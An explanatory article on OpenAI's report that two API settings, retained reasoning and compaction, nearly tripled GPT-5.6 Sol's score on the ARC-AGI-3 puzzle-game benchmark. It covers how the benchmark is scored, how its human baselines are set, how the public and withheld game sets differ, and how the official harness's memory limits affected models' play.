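# OpenAI's report that two API settings tripled GPT-5.6's score on ARC-AGI-3

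## What did OpenAI report, and what is ARC-AGI-3?

On 29 July 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, reported that one of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly tripled its score on ARC-AGI-3 after the company changed two settings. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark, a standard test for comparing AI models, made up of unfamiliar puzzle games that players have to work out without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation designed the games and runs the benchmark. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), by Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders, reports that Sol scored 13.3% on the 25 openly available games with the official test setup and 38.3% with the two settings on. Sol also wrote about a sixth as much text with the settings on. OpenAI's *The builder's guide to GPT-5.6* (2026), published for software developers on 13 August, gives the same figures with the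 comment "No changes to the model".

Both settings affect how much of its earlier play the model can use. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning available on later turns. Compaction replaces the history with a shorter version when it gets too long. OpenAI uses both in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, and outside developers can turn them on too. As *When the harness decides success* (2026) points out, Bigio and Sanders published only the joint effect, so their post doesn't show how much of the 25-point gain came from each setting.

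News coverage that month often gave a lower official score for the same model, 7.8%. ARC Prize measured that score on a separate set of 55 unpublished games, which are harder than the public ones. The like-for-like comparison in OpenAI's post is between 13.3% and 38.3%.

### What a player sees

The video at the top of OpenAI's post shows a public game called cd82. ARC Prize tells players only the code and keeps the game's longer name private, so that the name doesn't hint at what the game is about. When the game opens, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours, and can choose from a handful of actions. No text explains the rules or the aim.

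ARC Prize's documentation lists a reset and seven numbered actions, and each game offers some of the seven. ACTION1 to ACTION4 correspond loosely to up, down, left and right. ACTION5 does something specific to the game, ACTION6 clicks on a cell, and ACTION7 undoes the last move. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game called cd82, in which ACTION3 is nominally "left" but rotates a container, and ACTION5 makes the container pour or dip paint. The player has to discover what these actions do and also work out the aim, which is to turn the container the right way and use the paint to recreate a target in the top-left corner.

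Nothing in a game moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026), a paper on learning the rules of such games, describes the format with two equations. The game is a program with a hidden state $s_t$, and an action $a_t$ takes it to the next state by a fixed rule, $s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)$. The player sees a grid drawn from that state, $o_t = \rho(s_t)$. Because $T$ involves no chance, the same action in the same state always has the same result, so a player can rely on an experiment that has worked once. The player never sees $T$ and can only infer it by comparing the grid before and after an action and remembering the results, so a setting that affects memory can matter a lot.

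A level ends when the player reaches the hidden goal, and the next one applies the same rules to a new layout, often with something added. In FT09, another public game, small patterned tiles show which of their neighbours must match a reference colour and which must differ from it. Later levels add controls that change several tiles at once, as *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) describes. The foundation's own paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains that each game has at least six levels. The first is a tutorial, easy enough that random play sometimes gets through it, and the later ones require a player to combine what the earlier ones taught. To rule out luck after the first level, the developers ran automatic tests of up to a million random steps and required that the later levels stay unbeaten. *Schema* (2026) counts 183 levels across the 25 public games.

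A player can also pass a level without understanding it. ARC Prize's reviewers found a clear case in the replays of Claude Opus 4.7, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. In the game ka59, Opus worked from the mistaken theory that a click teleported its piece, but still cleared the first level in 37 actions. The second level required pushing pieces and matching shapes, and the run never recovered.

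### What the games are meant to test

ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, and AGI for artificial general intelligence, which the foundation defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The two earlier versions of the benchmark, from 2019 and 2025, used still puzzles in which the solver saw a few pairs of grids and had to work out the rule that turned one grid in each pair into the other. In the third version, the solver takes actions to complete levels, and its score depends on how many levels it completes and how few actions it needs.

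*ARC-AGI-3* names four abilities that the games should require. Exploration means getting information by trying things, such as pressing ACTION3 in cd82 to see what happens. Modelling means turning those observations into rules that predict what an action will do next. Goal-setting means working out what the goal is, which most tests state. In cd82, nobody tells the player to copy the pattern in the corner, so the player has to work that out. Planning and execution means finding a sequence of actions that leads to the goal and changing course when a result is unexpected.

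A model can have some of these abilities and still fail a game completely. In cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified the rotation by its fourth step and the paint by its sixth, but it never combined the two into a plan and scored 0%. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.5 got stuck treating the game as a simulation of falling sand or as the colour-filling puzzle Flood-It. When OpenAI published its post, no frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) had got past the first level of cd82 on the public leaderboard. In OpenAI's video, Sol solves all six levels with the two settings on. This is a single game that OpenAI chose to show, so the average over 25 games is much better evidence.

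ARC Prize tried to keep outside knowledge from deciding the result. The games rely on ideas that people have from early childhood: objects persist and collide, shapes have symmetries, things fall, and some things pursue goals. They contain no letters, numbers, or conventions such as green for "go". Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize considered it for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level on their first encounter with it. The 100% human score in ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) means that people have solved every game, not that a typical person finishes all of them.

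### How a model plays

A person can play cd82 in a web browser. A language model only takes in and produces text, so it needs a program, called a harness, to connect it to the game. The harness sends the model what the game shows, carries out the actions the model chooses, and controls what the model sees from earlier turns.

Suppose Sol has just started cd82. The harness writes the grid out as text and sends it to OpenAI's computers in an API request. OpenAI's API (application programming interface) lets outside software use the model. The model first writes private reasoning, perhaps that the shape in the middle could be a container and that ACTION3 is worth a try. Then it writes a visible reply that names ACTION3. The harness passes the action to the game, which returns a new grid. That completes one turn, and the next begins with another request.

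OpenAI's API does not show users a model's full private reasoning. ARC Prize staff wanted to study how GPT-5.5 played, but the ordinary test runs returned none of its reasoning. They had to do a separate run in a mode meant to get the model to describe explicitly how it understood the game.

Models handle text in tokens, small chunks that are often a word or part of a word. According to OpenAI, its models use about one token for each character of a grid, so a 64-by-64 grid takes at least 4,096 tokens. For its own run, OpenAI limited the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at one time, to 175,000 tokens. About forty grids would fill that window, and games can go on much longer than forty turns. In one game, Opus 4.7 discovered the new rule of the second level at step 227.

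Output tokens are the tokens a model writes, including its private reasoning. In OpenAI's experiment, the number of output tokens fell about sixfold. That number depends partly on the model's reasoning effort, a setting with six steps from "none" to "max". Willison (2026) had all three GPT-5.6 models draw a pelican on a bicycle at every step. The cost per drawing ranged from 0.71 cents, for the model Luna at "none", to 48.55 cents, for Sol at "max". OpenAI's threefold gain on ARC-AGI-3 is also for Sol at "max".

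The model retains nothing between requests. On turn 6, its only record of turn 5 is what the harness, or the API on the harness's behalf, puts back into the context window. If Sol infers on turn 5 that ACTION3 rotates the container, but this appears only in its private reasoning, a harness that drops the reasoning makes Sol work it out again. A person playing the same game would be in a similar position if they forgot every thought after each key press.

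### From launch to two published scores

The events fit into less than six months:

- 25 March 2026: ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI-3, and every frontier model it tests scores below 1%.
- 9 July 2026: OpenAI presents GPT-5.6, and Sol soon holds the record at 7.8%.
- 24 July 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reaches 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).
- 29 July 2026: OpenAI publishes its 38.3% for Sol on the public games.
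- Soon afterwards: ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet accepts general-purpose API settings as fair, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.
- 3 September 2026: ARC Prize announces that it will publish two labelled scores, one for each of two harnesses.

The September announcement came with results for a newer model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% at best with the Standard harness, the foundation's minimal setup, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves private reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize has therefore since found in its own tests on withheld games that this kind of change can change a score substantially, but the evidence for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from OpenAI.

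### Why the low score puzzled OpenAI

Bigio and Sanders began by contrasting Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3 with its success at other tasks. Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks that had been open for decades. It had also finished the video game Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen, and had beaten the card game Slay the Spire by operating a computer through Codex. But it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3's puzzles, which people often finish in minutes. The earlier GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%.

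Differences between the tasks explain part of this. The player of an ARC-AGI-3 game has to work out the goal, whereas a mathematical conjecture states exactly what needs proving. Pokémon FireRed came out in 2004, and the web is full of guides to it, so a model starts with a good deal of information about the game. OpenAI's best example is Slay the Spire 2, which came out after Sol's training data ended. Ethan Mollick, who writes about the uses of AI, showed Sol beating one of the game's randomised daily challenges. But even in that game, text on the cards explains what they do.

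Others had noticed the mismatch when GPT-5.6 came out. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, called the 7.8% both scandalously bad and scandalously good, because it was nearly twenty times GPT-5.5's score and Sol was the first frontier model that ARC Prize had verified as solving a whole game. According to ARC Prize's notes on the replays, which Alberto quoted, Sol almost always worked out a game's core mechanics and then failed in planning and execution. Alberto thought this looked like a memory weakness, so reaching 50% seemed to him a job for the software around the model. ARC Prize attributed the failures to the model's reasoning, which didn't combine what it had learned into a plan as the chain of inference got longer.

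The replays fit either account, because a player who cannot maintain a plan makes much the same mistakes as one whose plan disappears after each move. To tell the two accounts apart, someone had to keep the model fixed and change what it could remember.

ARC Prize's earlier analysis of GPT-5.5 prompted OpenAI's staff to read some of Sol's attempts, which led them to that experiment. At first they saw what ARC Prize had seen, a model that spent a long time on every action and made little progress. Then they looked at what the official harness sent the model. The harness left out the private reasoning from earlier actions, and as a game went on it also dropped the oldest moves. Sol therefore started every turn of a game like cd82 with a record of its recent moves and a few brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them.

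## How is an ARC-AGI-3 score calculated, and what does 38.3% mean?

A player's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on which levels it finishes and how many actions it takes to finish them. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* counts only moves that reach the game as actions. Sol was therefore not penalized for the extra thinking when it had to work out cd82 again on every turn, but it did lose points if being without its earlier reasoning led it to waste moves or leave a level unfinished.

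The foundation calls the measure Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE (pronounced "ray"). A model could score 38.3% by finishing every level of every game with about 1.6 times as many actions as the human baseline, or by matching the baseline on some levels and never finishing the others. Sol's score of 38.3% therefore doesn't mean that it solved 38.3% of the games or levels.

### From actions to a score

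The calculation starts with a single level. Let $h_l$ be the human baseline for level $l$, in actions, and $a_l$ the number of actions the model took. If the model finishes the level, its score for that level is the square of the ratio:

$$S_l = \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2$$

An unfinished level scores zero. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that also takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, argues for squaring the ratio because a plain ratio would be too generous. A player that took twice as many actions as the human baseline would still score 50%, and the score would separate near-human play less clearly from much poorer play.

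ARC Prize also caps the score for each level. Suppose people need 20 actions and a model finds an exploit that needs two. Without a cap, the ratio of 10 would be squared to give 100, which would outweigh every other level in the game. The cap is 1.15, but ARC Prize's paper and documentation apply it at different points. The equation in the paper caps the ratio before squaring it, so a level could score up to $1.15^2$, or 132%, although the text beside the equation gives a maximum of 115%. The current documentation squares the ratio first, then caps the result at 1.15.

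Other researchers apply the limit differently. *Schema* limits the squared value, while *Explore Before You Solve* (Liew, 2026) limits the ratio. The documentation is the better source because it is current and consistent with the paper's own text. The two versions give different scores only on levels that a model finishes in fewer actions than the baseline.

The level scores then go into a weighted average for the game, in which a level's weight is its number. Level 6 counts six times as much as level 1, which is only a tutorial. For a game with $n$ levels, of which the model finishes the first $k$, the game score is:

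$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l \, S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

The right-hand fraction is the weighted average, and the left-hand fraction caps it at the finished levels' share of the total weight. In a game with five levels, a model that finishes only the first four can't score more than 10/15, or 66.7%, however fast it plays. Without the cap, very quick play on the early levels could partly make up for never finishing the last one.

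The total score is the average of the game scores. Each game counts equally, so the six levels of cd82 together count as much as the ten levels of lf52.

ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human baseline number of actions on a level, because a full evaluation can cost tens of thousands of dollars. The paper calls the effect on scores negligible, since a level finished at exactly five times the baseline would earn only 4%. This holds for the level itself, but if stopping ends the whole game, as the paper's wording suggests, the model also loses its chance at the later levels, which carry more weight. A model that would have worked out how to play after six times the baseline could therefore lose much more than 4% of one level.

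A run can also end because it reaches a cost limit. ARC Prize's X thread *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that testing the model had cost more than the foundation's limit of $10,000, and that the foundation would set a maximum cost per game from then on. A model that thinks at length before every move could reach a cost limit before it reaches the limit on actions.

### Worked example: the six levels of cd82

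The weights in cd82 run from 1 to 6 and add up to 21. The table shows the score for different possible results. "Human pace" means using exactly the baseline number of actions.

| Result on cd82 | Calculation | Game score |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 only, at human pace | 1/21 | 4.8% |
| Levels 1 to 3, at human pace | 6/21 | 28.6% |
| Levels 1 to 4, at human pace | 10/21 | 47.6% |
| Levels 1 to 5, at human pace | 15/21 | 71.4% |
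| All six levels, at human pace | 21/21 | 100% |
| All six levels, with twice the human actions | (1/2)² | 25% |
| All six levels, with five times the human actions | (1/5)² | 4% |

Level 6 is worth as much as the first three levels together. A player that finishes the entire game but takes five times as many actions as a human scores lower than one that plays the tutorial well and then gets stuck. A low score on a game can therefore mean that the player never understood it or that it understood it late.

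The disputed limit of 1.15 matters for models that score near the top of the scale by beating the human baseline on most levels. Suppose a model finishes the first five levels of cd82 in so few actions that each level's score reaches the limit. Under the documentation's rule, it can take up to 26% more actions than the baseline on level 6 and still get 100% for the game. Under the paper's equation, it could take more than twice as many actions as the baseline. The limit probably matters much less for Sol, whose averages are well below 100%.

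### What a tripled score can consist of

The rise from 13.3% to 38.3% is a factor of 2.9, but Sol need not have solved three times as many levels.

If Sol finishes exactly the same levels both times and no level reaches the limit, the score depends only on the number of actions. Because of the squaring, the score rises faster than the number of actions falls. To multiply its score by 2.9, Sol would have to divide its actions on every level by the square root of 2.9, or about 1.7, which means taking 41% fewer. A model that finishes every level of every game scores about 13.3% if it takes 2.7 times as many actions as humans, and about 38.3% if it takes 1.6 times as many.

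Now suppose Sol keeps the same pace but finishes more levels. In a six-level game, going from two finished levels to four at human pace raises the score from 14.3% to 47.6%. The score more than triples, although the number of finished levels only doubles, because later levels count for more.

OpenAI reported the average scores without dividing the gain between these two effects. There are some hints that finishing more levels contributed more, such as Sol's complete run of cd82 in OpenAI's video. ARC Prize later found a nearly all-or-nothing pattern in frontier models: once a model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. That finding comes from its report on GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger player than Sol, so it may not apply fully to Sol in July.

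Any saving in actions would have been a by-product of better play because, according to OpenAI, models don't know how ARC Prize will score them and can't see their score as they play. They get the grid and the current level number.

*Schema* shows roughly how scores relate to games won. In its experiments, Sol played through Codex and won 15 of the 25 public games, for a score of 62.3%. With the paper's own harness, which has the model write and test a program that predicts the game, Sol won all 25 and scored 96.7%. It lost the other 3.3 points only on levels where it took more actions than the human baseline.

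### Who the human in the score is

ARC Prize sets the 100% mark, or baseline, separately for each level. It ranks only the people who finished the level on their first encounter with the game, by the number of actions they used, and takes the middle person's count. If the number of finishers is even, it takes the higher of the two middle counts. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* records that eight of 11 testers finished cd82, so the fifth-lowest count among those eight would be the baseline for its last level. The baseline for a whole game can combine the results of several people.

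Until April 2026, ARC Prize used a stricter baseline, the second-best player, and capped the score for each level at 100%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) dates the change to 14 April. The foundation had found at least one level where an early choice, made before the player could know better, put the lowest action count out of reach. One unlucky choice could therefore decide a player's score when it was measured against a near-perfect run. The cap also meant that a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still scored below 100% overall. The new rules raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and AI. Both of Sol's scores date from months later, so the change doesn't affect the comparison between them.

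ARC Prize bases its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games on a different standard, which is that at least two testers must finish each game. ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games on 486 people, and the finished benchmark has 135 games. The foundation dropped or revised games that too few people could solve, so the 100% partly results from selection.

ARC Prize's published records for the 25 public games add up to 342 plays by individual people, who finished every level in 145 of them, or 42%. All ten testers finished r11l, but only two of 14 finished bp35 and two of 12 finished sp80. Eight of 11 finished cd82, which made it one of the easier games for people.

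OpenAI's estimate that the average human tester scored 48% is consistent with those records. More than half of the plays ended before the last level. About half of the people who finished a level were slower than the baseline, because the baseline is that group's median. But testers could still score well without finishing a game. Four of those who didn't finish bp35 cleared eight of its nine levels, which allows a score of up to 80%.

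OpenAI estimated the 48% from ARC Prize's gameplay logs, and it probably understates what people can do when they persist. ARC Prize paid its testers about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Staff asked testers to wrap up after 20 minutes on a game, and the limit was 30 minutes. But the median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, so many people seem to have moved on to another game long before their time ran out. The bonus also didn't reward solving a game in fewer moves.

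With that caution, Sol's score is easier to interpret against the average tester's 48% than against 100%. Sol scored a little over a quarter of that average with the official harness and about four fifths of it with the two settings on.

momom2, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, called the contrast between humans at 100% and AI below 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize had chosen its measure to get the result it wanted. The commenter argued that humans get 100% because ARC Prize defines the successful players as 100%, and that the paper never gives people's average score. That is a fair description of the definition, and it explains why the headline comparison at launch made the difference between models and ordinary people look bigger than it was. But people in general don't score high on this measure if the average tester gets only 48%. The commenter also overstated how close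 the score is to a yes-or-no test of matching the best human. The baseline is a middling successful player, and a model that takes 40% more actions than that player still gets about half marks.

### Public and withheld games

The 135 games fall into three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games, which ARC Prize also calls the public demo. ARC Prize uses the 55 semi-private games to test commercial models for its leaderboard, which means sending the games to the companies' computers. Under its *Official Testing Policy*, ARC Prize requires the companies to agree not to keep any of the data but accepts that some may leak over time, which is why the set is only semi-private. The other 55 games are fully private. ARC Prize uses them for its prize competition and shares them with very few partners.

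Sol's official 7.8% is a semi-private score, so it isn't the right baseline for the 38.3%. The Decoder put the two side by side, but dividing one by the other gives a factor of 4.9 instead of 2.9 because the two scores come from different games.

ARC Prize leaves scores from the public games off its official leaderboard. In its paper, it calls testing on these games "emphatically not a valid measure of progress towards AGI", because developers can study the games and prepare for them. To demonstrate this, it released a program that scores 100% on all 25 by replaying human moves. This is a strong objection to using 38.3% as a measure of how capable Sol is, but it applies less to the comparison between 13.3% and 38.3%, since anything Sol had learned about the public games in training was available to it in both tests.

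It is less clear which set is harder. The April 2026 version of the paper describes the public games as "materially easier" than the withheld ones, for people and for AI, and says the withheld games use a wider range of mechanics. On 1 June, in its thread about Opus 4.8, ARC Prize repeated that it had designed the public games to be easier and used this to explain the model's higher score on them. But by late November, ARC Prize's testing policy stated that the public demo is harder than the semi-private set and that ARC Prize expects semi-private scores to be higher. This appears in the rules for outside developers who want ARC Prize to verify a result, which allow their public and semi-private scores on ARC-AGI-3 to differ by up to 15 percentage points.

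That version of the policy mentions GPT-6 Astra, so it dates from September 2026 or later. It gives no reason for the reversal. The scores of models that played both sets support the earlier description. The GPT-5.6 figures below are those collected in *Schema*, and the Opus 4.8 figures are from ARC Prize's thread.

| Model | Public set | Semi-private set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 7.8% |
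| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.9% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0% | 0.2% |

Another post in the same thread gives Opus 4.8's semi-private score as 1.4%. Luna is the only model in the table that did better on the withheld games, but we can learn very little from its result, because a model could reach 0.2% on 55 games by completing two or three tutorial levels at human pace and failing everything else.

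The order may have changed for stronger models. The list in *Schema*, which runs to September 2026, can't settle this because it has no public score for Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, the two models with the highest semi-private scores in it. The policy sentence could also be a mistake. But for Sol with the official harness in July, the public games were clearly easier.

Because of this uncertainty, the 38.3% can't be converted into a semi-private score. If the ratio between Sol's two official scores also held with the settings on, 38.3% on the public games would correspond to about 22% on the semi-private ones. With Opus 4.8's ratio, it would be about 12%. If the later policy is right, the semi-private score would be higher than 38.3%. The 30.2% that ARC Prize reported for Opus 5 is a semi-private score, so comparing it with the 38.3% doesn't show which model plays better.

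### Differences in harness and prompt

Even two scores on the same games may not be comparable if the models used different harnesses. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, many reports compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Both are semi-private scores, but as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains, Astra used the Provider Adapter harness and Sol used the Standard one. The Next Web admitted that its own launch coverage had made the comparison without mentioning the harness. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the figure to compare with Sol's 7.8%.

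The mistake is easy to make because in late November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed a single ARC-AGI-3 figure per release, with 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in the same column. By then several newer models were above 95%, and GPT-6.2 had reached 100%. Small differences between the listed scores may also be due to chance, because the foundation runs each test only once.

ARC Prize also changed the prompt it gives the models. The original told a model that its entire reply would carry over to the next turn. ARC Prize noticed that GPT and Gemini models, unlike the others, often replied with only an action such as "ACTION1", so they had nothing useful to carry over. When it tested Opus 4.8, it switched to a prompt that explicitly invites the model to add notes for later turns. It didn't retest the six models it had already scored, because that would have cost about $40,000. GPT-5.5 had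 scored 0.4% a month earlier under the old prompt, and Sol was tested under the new one, so part of the jump from 0.4% to 7.8% may come from the change of prompt.

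## What did the official setup let the model remember?

Sol could see only the grids and its own visible replies from earlier turns, not its private reasoning. The official harness, which ARC Prize has called the Standard harness since September 2026, kept up to 175,000 characters of this history.

### One turn of cd82

Before Sol's seventh move in cd82, for example, the harness sends OpenAI's API a system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of a conversation), the grids and replies from the first six moves, and the current grid. The launch version of the prompt, which *ARC-AGI-3* prints in full, has five short sentences. It tells the model that it is playing a game and should try to win, explains how to name an action, and ends with "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." By the time ARC Prize tested Sol, the prompt also invited the model to leave itself notes.

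Sol reasons in private before it replies. According to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, the harness accepts either ordinary text that contains the name of an available action or a structured reply with exactly one action. A click also needs two coordinates between 0 and 63. If a structured reply is invalid, the harness requests another before sending anything to the game. In ordinary text, Sol can write notes around the action, and the harness uses the last action Sol names.

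The harness then passes the action to the game, adds the reply and the new grid to the record, and discards the private reasoning. Suppose Sol had reasoned that ACTION3 turns the container, that ACTION5 pours the paint, and that it should turn the container twice and then pour, but its visible reply was only "ACTION3 turns the container. ACTION3". On the eighth move, Sol's record would show that ACTION3 turns the container and that the container has turned once, but not the plan to turn it again and then pour. The plan would be in the record if Sol had included it in the reply.

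The model therefore had to fill its own memory. ARC Prize likewise says the Standard harness leaves the model to decide what to preserve in its visible notes. By contrast, OpenAI says that in training its models' private reasoning stays in the conversation history, so they have little reason to copy their conclusions into their replies. That may be why Sol's notes were brief, although OpenAI doesn't make this connection.

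A later result for GPT-6 Astra suggests that it can matter a lot whether a model's reasoning is private or visible. With the Standard harness, ARC Prize measured 35.2% for Astra with its reasoning effort at "none" and 17.5% at "low", although more reasoning normally helps. This may be because a model that does no private reasoning has to put whatever it works out in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. The drop disappeared with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves private reasoning, where Astra scored 96.7% at "none" and 98.0% at "low". The explanation is an inference, since ARC Prize doesn't comment on the drop. ARC Prize also doesn't average its scores over several runs.

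### How far back the record went

The 175,000-character limit worked by rolling truncation: whenever the conversation grew past the limit, the harness removed the oldest messages. A grid has 64 × 64 cells. If the harness writes each cell as a single character, the number of grids that fit is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{175{,}000}{64 \times 64} \right\rfloor = \lfloor 42.7 \rfloor = 42$$

This is the most that could fit. Anything the harness writes between the cells takes up room too:

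| How the harness writes a grid | Characters per grid | Grids that fit |
|---|---|---|
| One character per cell | 4,096 | 42 |
| The same, with a line break after each row | 4,160 | 42 |
| A comma between cells and a line break after each row | 8,192 | 21 |
| A comma and a space between cells and a line break after each row | 12,224 | 14 |

Sol's own replies also counted towards the limit. Even in the most compact format, 42 grids leave fewer than 3,000 characters for everything else. A model that wrote a 500-character note on every turn would have room for about 38 turns, so it could keep better notes only by giving up older grids.

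Animations further reduce the number of turns the record covers. Some actions return a series of frames instead of one, for example when an object slides across the screen. If every action in a game returned five frames and the harness passed all of them on, the record would cover only the last eight turns.

Many games last much longer than this. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that level 6 of the public game vc33 takes about 50 actions at human pace, so even an efficient player would no longer see the start of the level by the end. ARC Prize lets a model use up to five times the human number of actions, or about 250 on this level, and 42 grids would cover about a sixth of them. Astra's replays include a note from frame 708 of the game wa30, when 42 frames would be about 6% of the game so far.

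The setup dropped the model's notes along with the old grids, because it treated replies like any other message. If Sol worked out a rule on turn 5 and wrote it down, it could no longer see the note after about forty more turns unless it had copied the note into a later reply. A model can keep its notes by repeatedly rewriting them. In the game s5i5, Astra was still recording the level, the position of a rotating part and the lengths of several mechanisms at frame 219, in a compact shorthand it had made up during play. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but found Astra's unusually precise and dense.

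Truncation also keeps the context window nearly full for the rest of a long game. OpenAI counts this as a second drawback, since a fuller window can make a model perform slightly worse.

### Which API the harness used

These games could run on either of two OpenAI developer interfaces. OpenAI recommends the newer Responses API, which can carry private reasoning from one request to the next, over the older Chat Completions API. When The Decoder covered the dispute, it was unclear whether ARC Prize had used an older "OpenAI-style completions API" that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If so, the same harness could have given models from different companies different amounts of memory.

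ARC Prize's public documentation doesn't settle this because it doesn't specify which OpenAI interface the harness calls. It lists the providers whose models the harness can run (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies) and refers developers to the code for details. For Sol, the direct evidence that the harness dropped private reasoning is OpenAI's account of what it found when it examined the runs.

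The published descriptions also don't mention any change to the harness between July and September. In both OpenAI's July account and ARC Prize's September account, the model keeps its notes but not its private reasoning. Both accounts are too general to rule out smaller changes, such as a different character limit.

### Why ARC Prize kept the setup minimal

ARC Prize wants its official score to reflect what a model can do on a problem nobody has prepared it for. The more the surrounding software helps, the harder it is to tell whether a good score is due to the model or to the software's programmers. The foundation therefore gives models no tools and no hints about strategy. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that future AGI systems won't need outside help tailored to a task. It describes the official test as using no harness, meaning no software designed to improve play.

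A minimal setup can also expose weaknesses that better software would hide, such as a model's failure to write down what it has learned, which would be harder to notice if the harness took notes for it. ARC Prize considers choosing what to keep part of what the games test, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve them under these conditions.

The foundation supports its position with an experiment from before the launch. It had researchers build harnesses around three public games, then tested them on the full public set. The results varied widely. On a version of the game tr87, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University, but on bp35 it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that models could read the grids well enough, and that gains from specially engineered harnesses don't carry over to new games.

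The Duke harness let the model run code to search its own action history. With that help, a model that had scored zero on tr87 played it almost perfectly, so the zero didn't show that the game was beyond it. The experiment can't separate the benefit of remembering more from the benefit of running code. But tr87 isn't one of the three games that the paper names as the researchers' targets, so the harness seems to have helped on at least one game it wasn't built for.

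In the same paper, ARC Prize calls context management "a central challenge" of the benchmark and warns that a simple rolling window of grids quickly uses up a model's context. The official harness nevertheless used a rolling window.

The official setup also weakens the comparison between AI and people. ARC Prize tries to give both the same test, and its human testers, like a model without tools, had no scratch pad and could not run code. But the testers could remember their thoughts from one move to the next without writing them down. Sol could not do this in the official harness, so a low official score could reflect poor note-taking as well as poor reasoning.

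### What 160 replays showed about two earlier models

ARC Prize's analysis of 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, published on 1 May 2026, prompted OpenAI to look into Sol's runs. It can also be used to check how far memory loss explains the failures. ARC Prize staff first wrote out the correct strategy for each public game, then had two AI coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, compare the models' reasoning with those strategies. The staff looked for patterns across games and between the two models, then checked the findings by hand.

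ARC Prize identified three common failures and attributed them to the models, but didn't test whether the harness had contributed. The step numbers in its examples allow a rough check, if the 175,000-character limit already applied that spring. Two moves less than about forty steps apart could still have been in the record together, provided the grids took up little space.

ARC Prize says the dominant pattern is **a correct observation that never becomes a rule**. In the game cn04, Opus 4.7 had found by step 23 that it could rotate a piece and then place it. By step 60 it was wrongly trying to make whole shapes overlap, and it mistook changes in the top row for progress. The earlier success was only 37 steps back, so it may still have been in the model's context. In cd82, Opus discovered the rotation and paint effects within two steps of each other but never combined them. Truncation can't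 explain that failure, but the loss of private reasoning could, because a plan to combine two effects may exist only in the reasoning. Whether it did depends on how much of its thinking Opus put into its replies.

**Mistaking the game for a familiar one.** The models explained what they saw in terms of Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Pong and other games from their training data. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, which is about combinations of keys, as the brick-breaking game Breakout. Lost memory can't cause a misreading on the first turn, when there is nothing to forget, but it could cause a model to keep coming up with new ones. In ar25, GPT-5.5 correctly named the mirror effect, then moved on to explanations based on Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. A model that has to interpret the game from scratch on every turn might well change its explanation like this, but so might a model that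 has trouble settling on a theory.

**Winning a level without learning the game.** In ar25, Opus 4.7 understood the mirrored movement by step 4 and cleared the first level. At step 227, on the second level, it discovered that it could move the axis of the mirror, but then it invented rules about punching holes and needing a flip. Truncation had already removed the first level's grids from the record, which may have deprived Opus of useful evidence, but it is less likely to explain why Opus abandoned a discovery it had just made. In ka59, the first level took only 37 actions, so the whole level was still in the record when the second began. Opus's theory about teleporting was already wrong by then, so forgetting can't have caused the error.

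Opus 4.7's failures are harder to explain by lost memory, because Opus repeated its mistakes, while a model that keeps forgetting should keep changing its theory. In ka59, it carried its theory from the first level into the second, where the theory became the rule "click each target to fill it". Either the theory survived in some form or Opus arrived at the same mistake again and again. A harness that preserved more of Opus's reasoning would have kept this mistake too.

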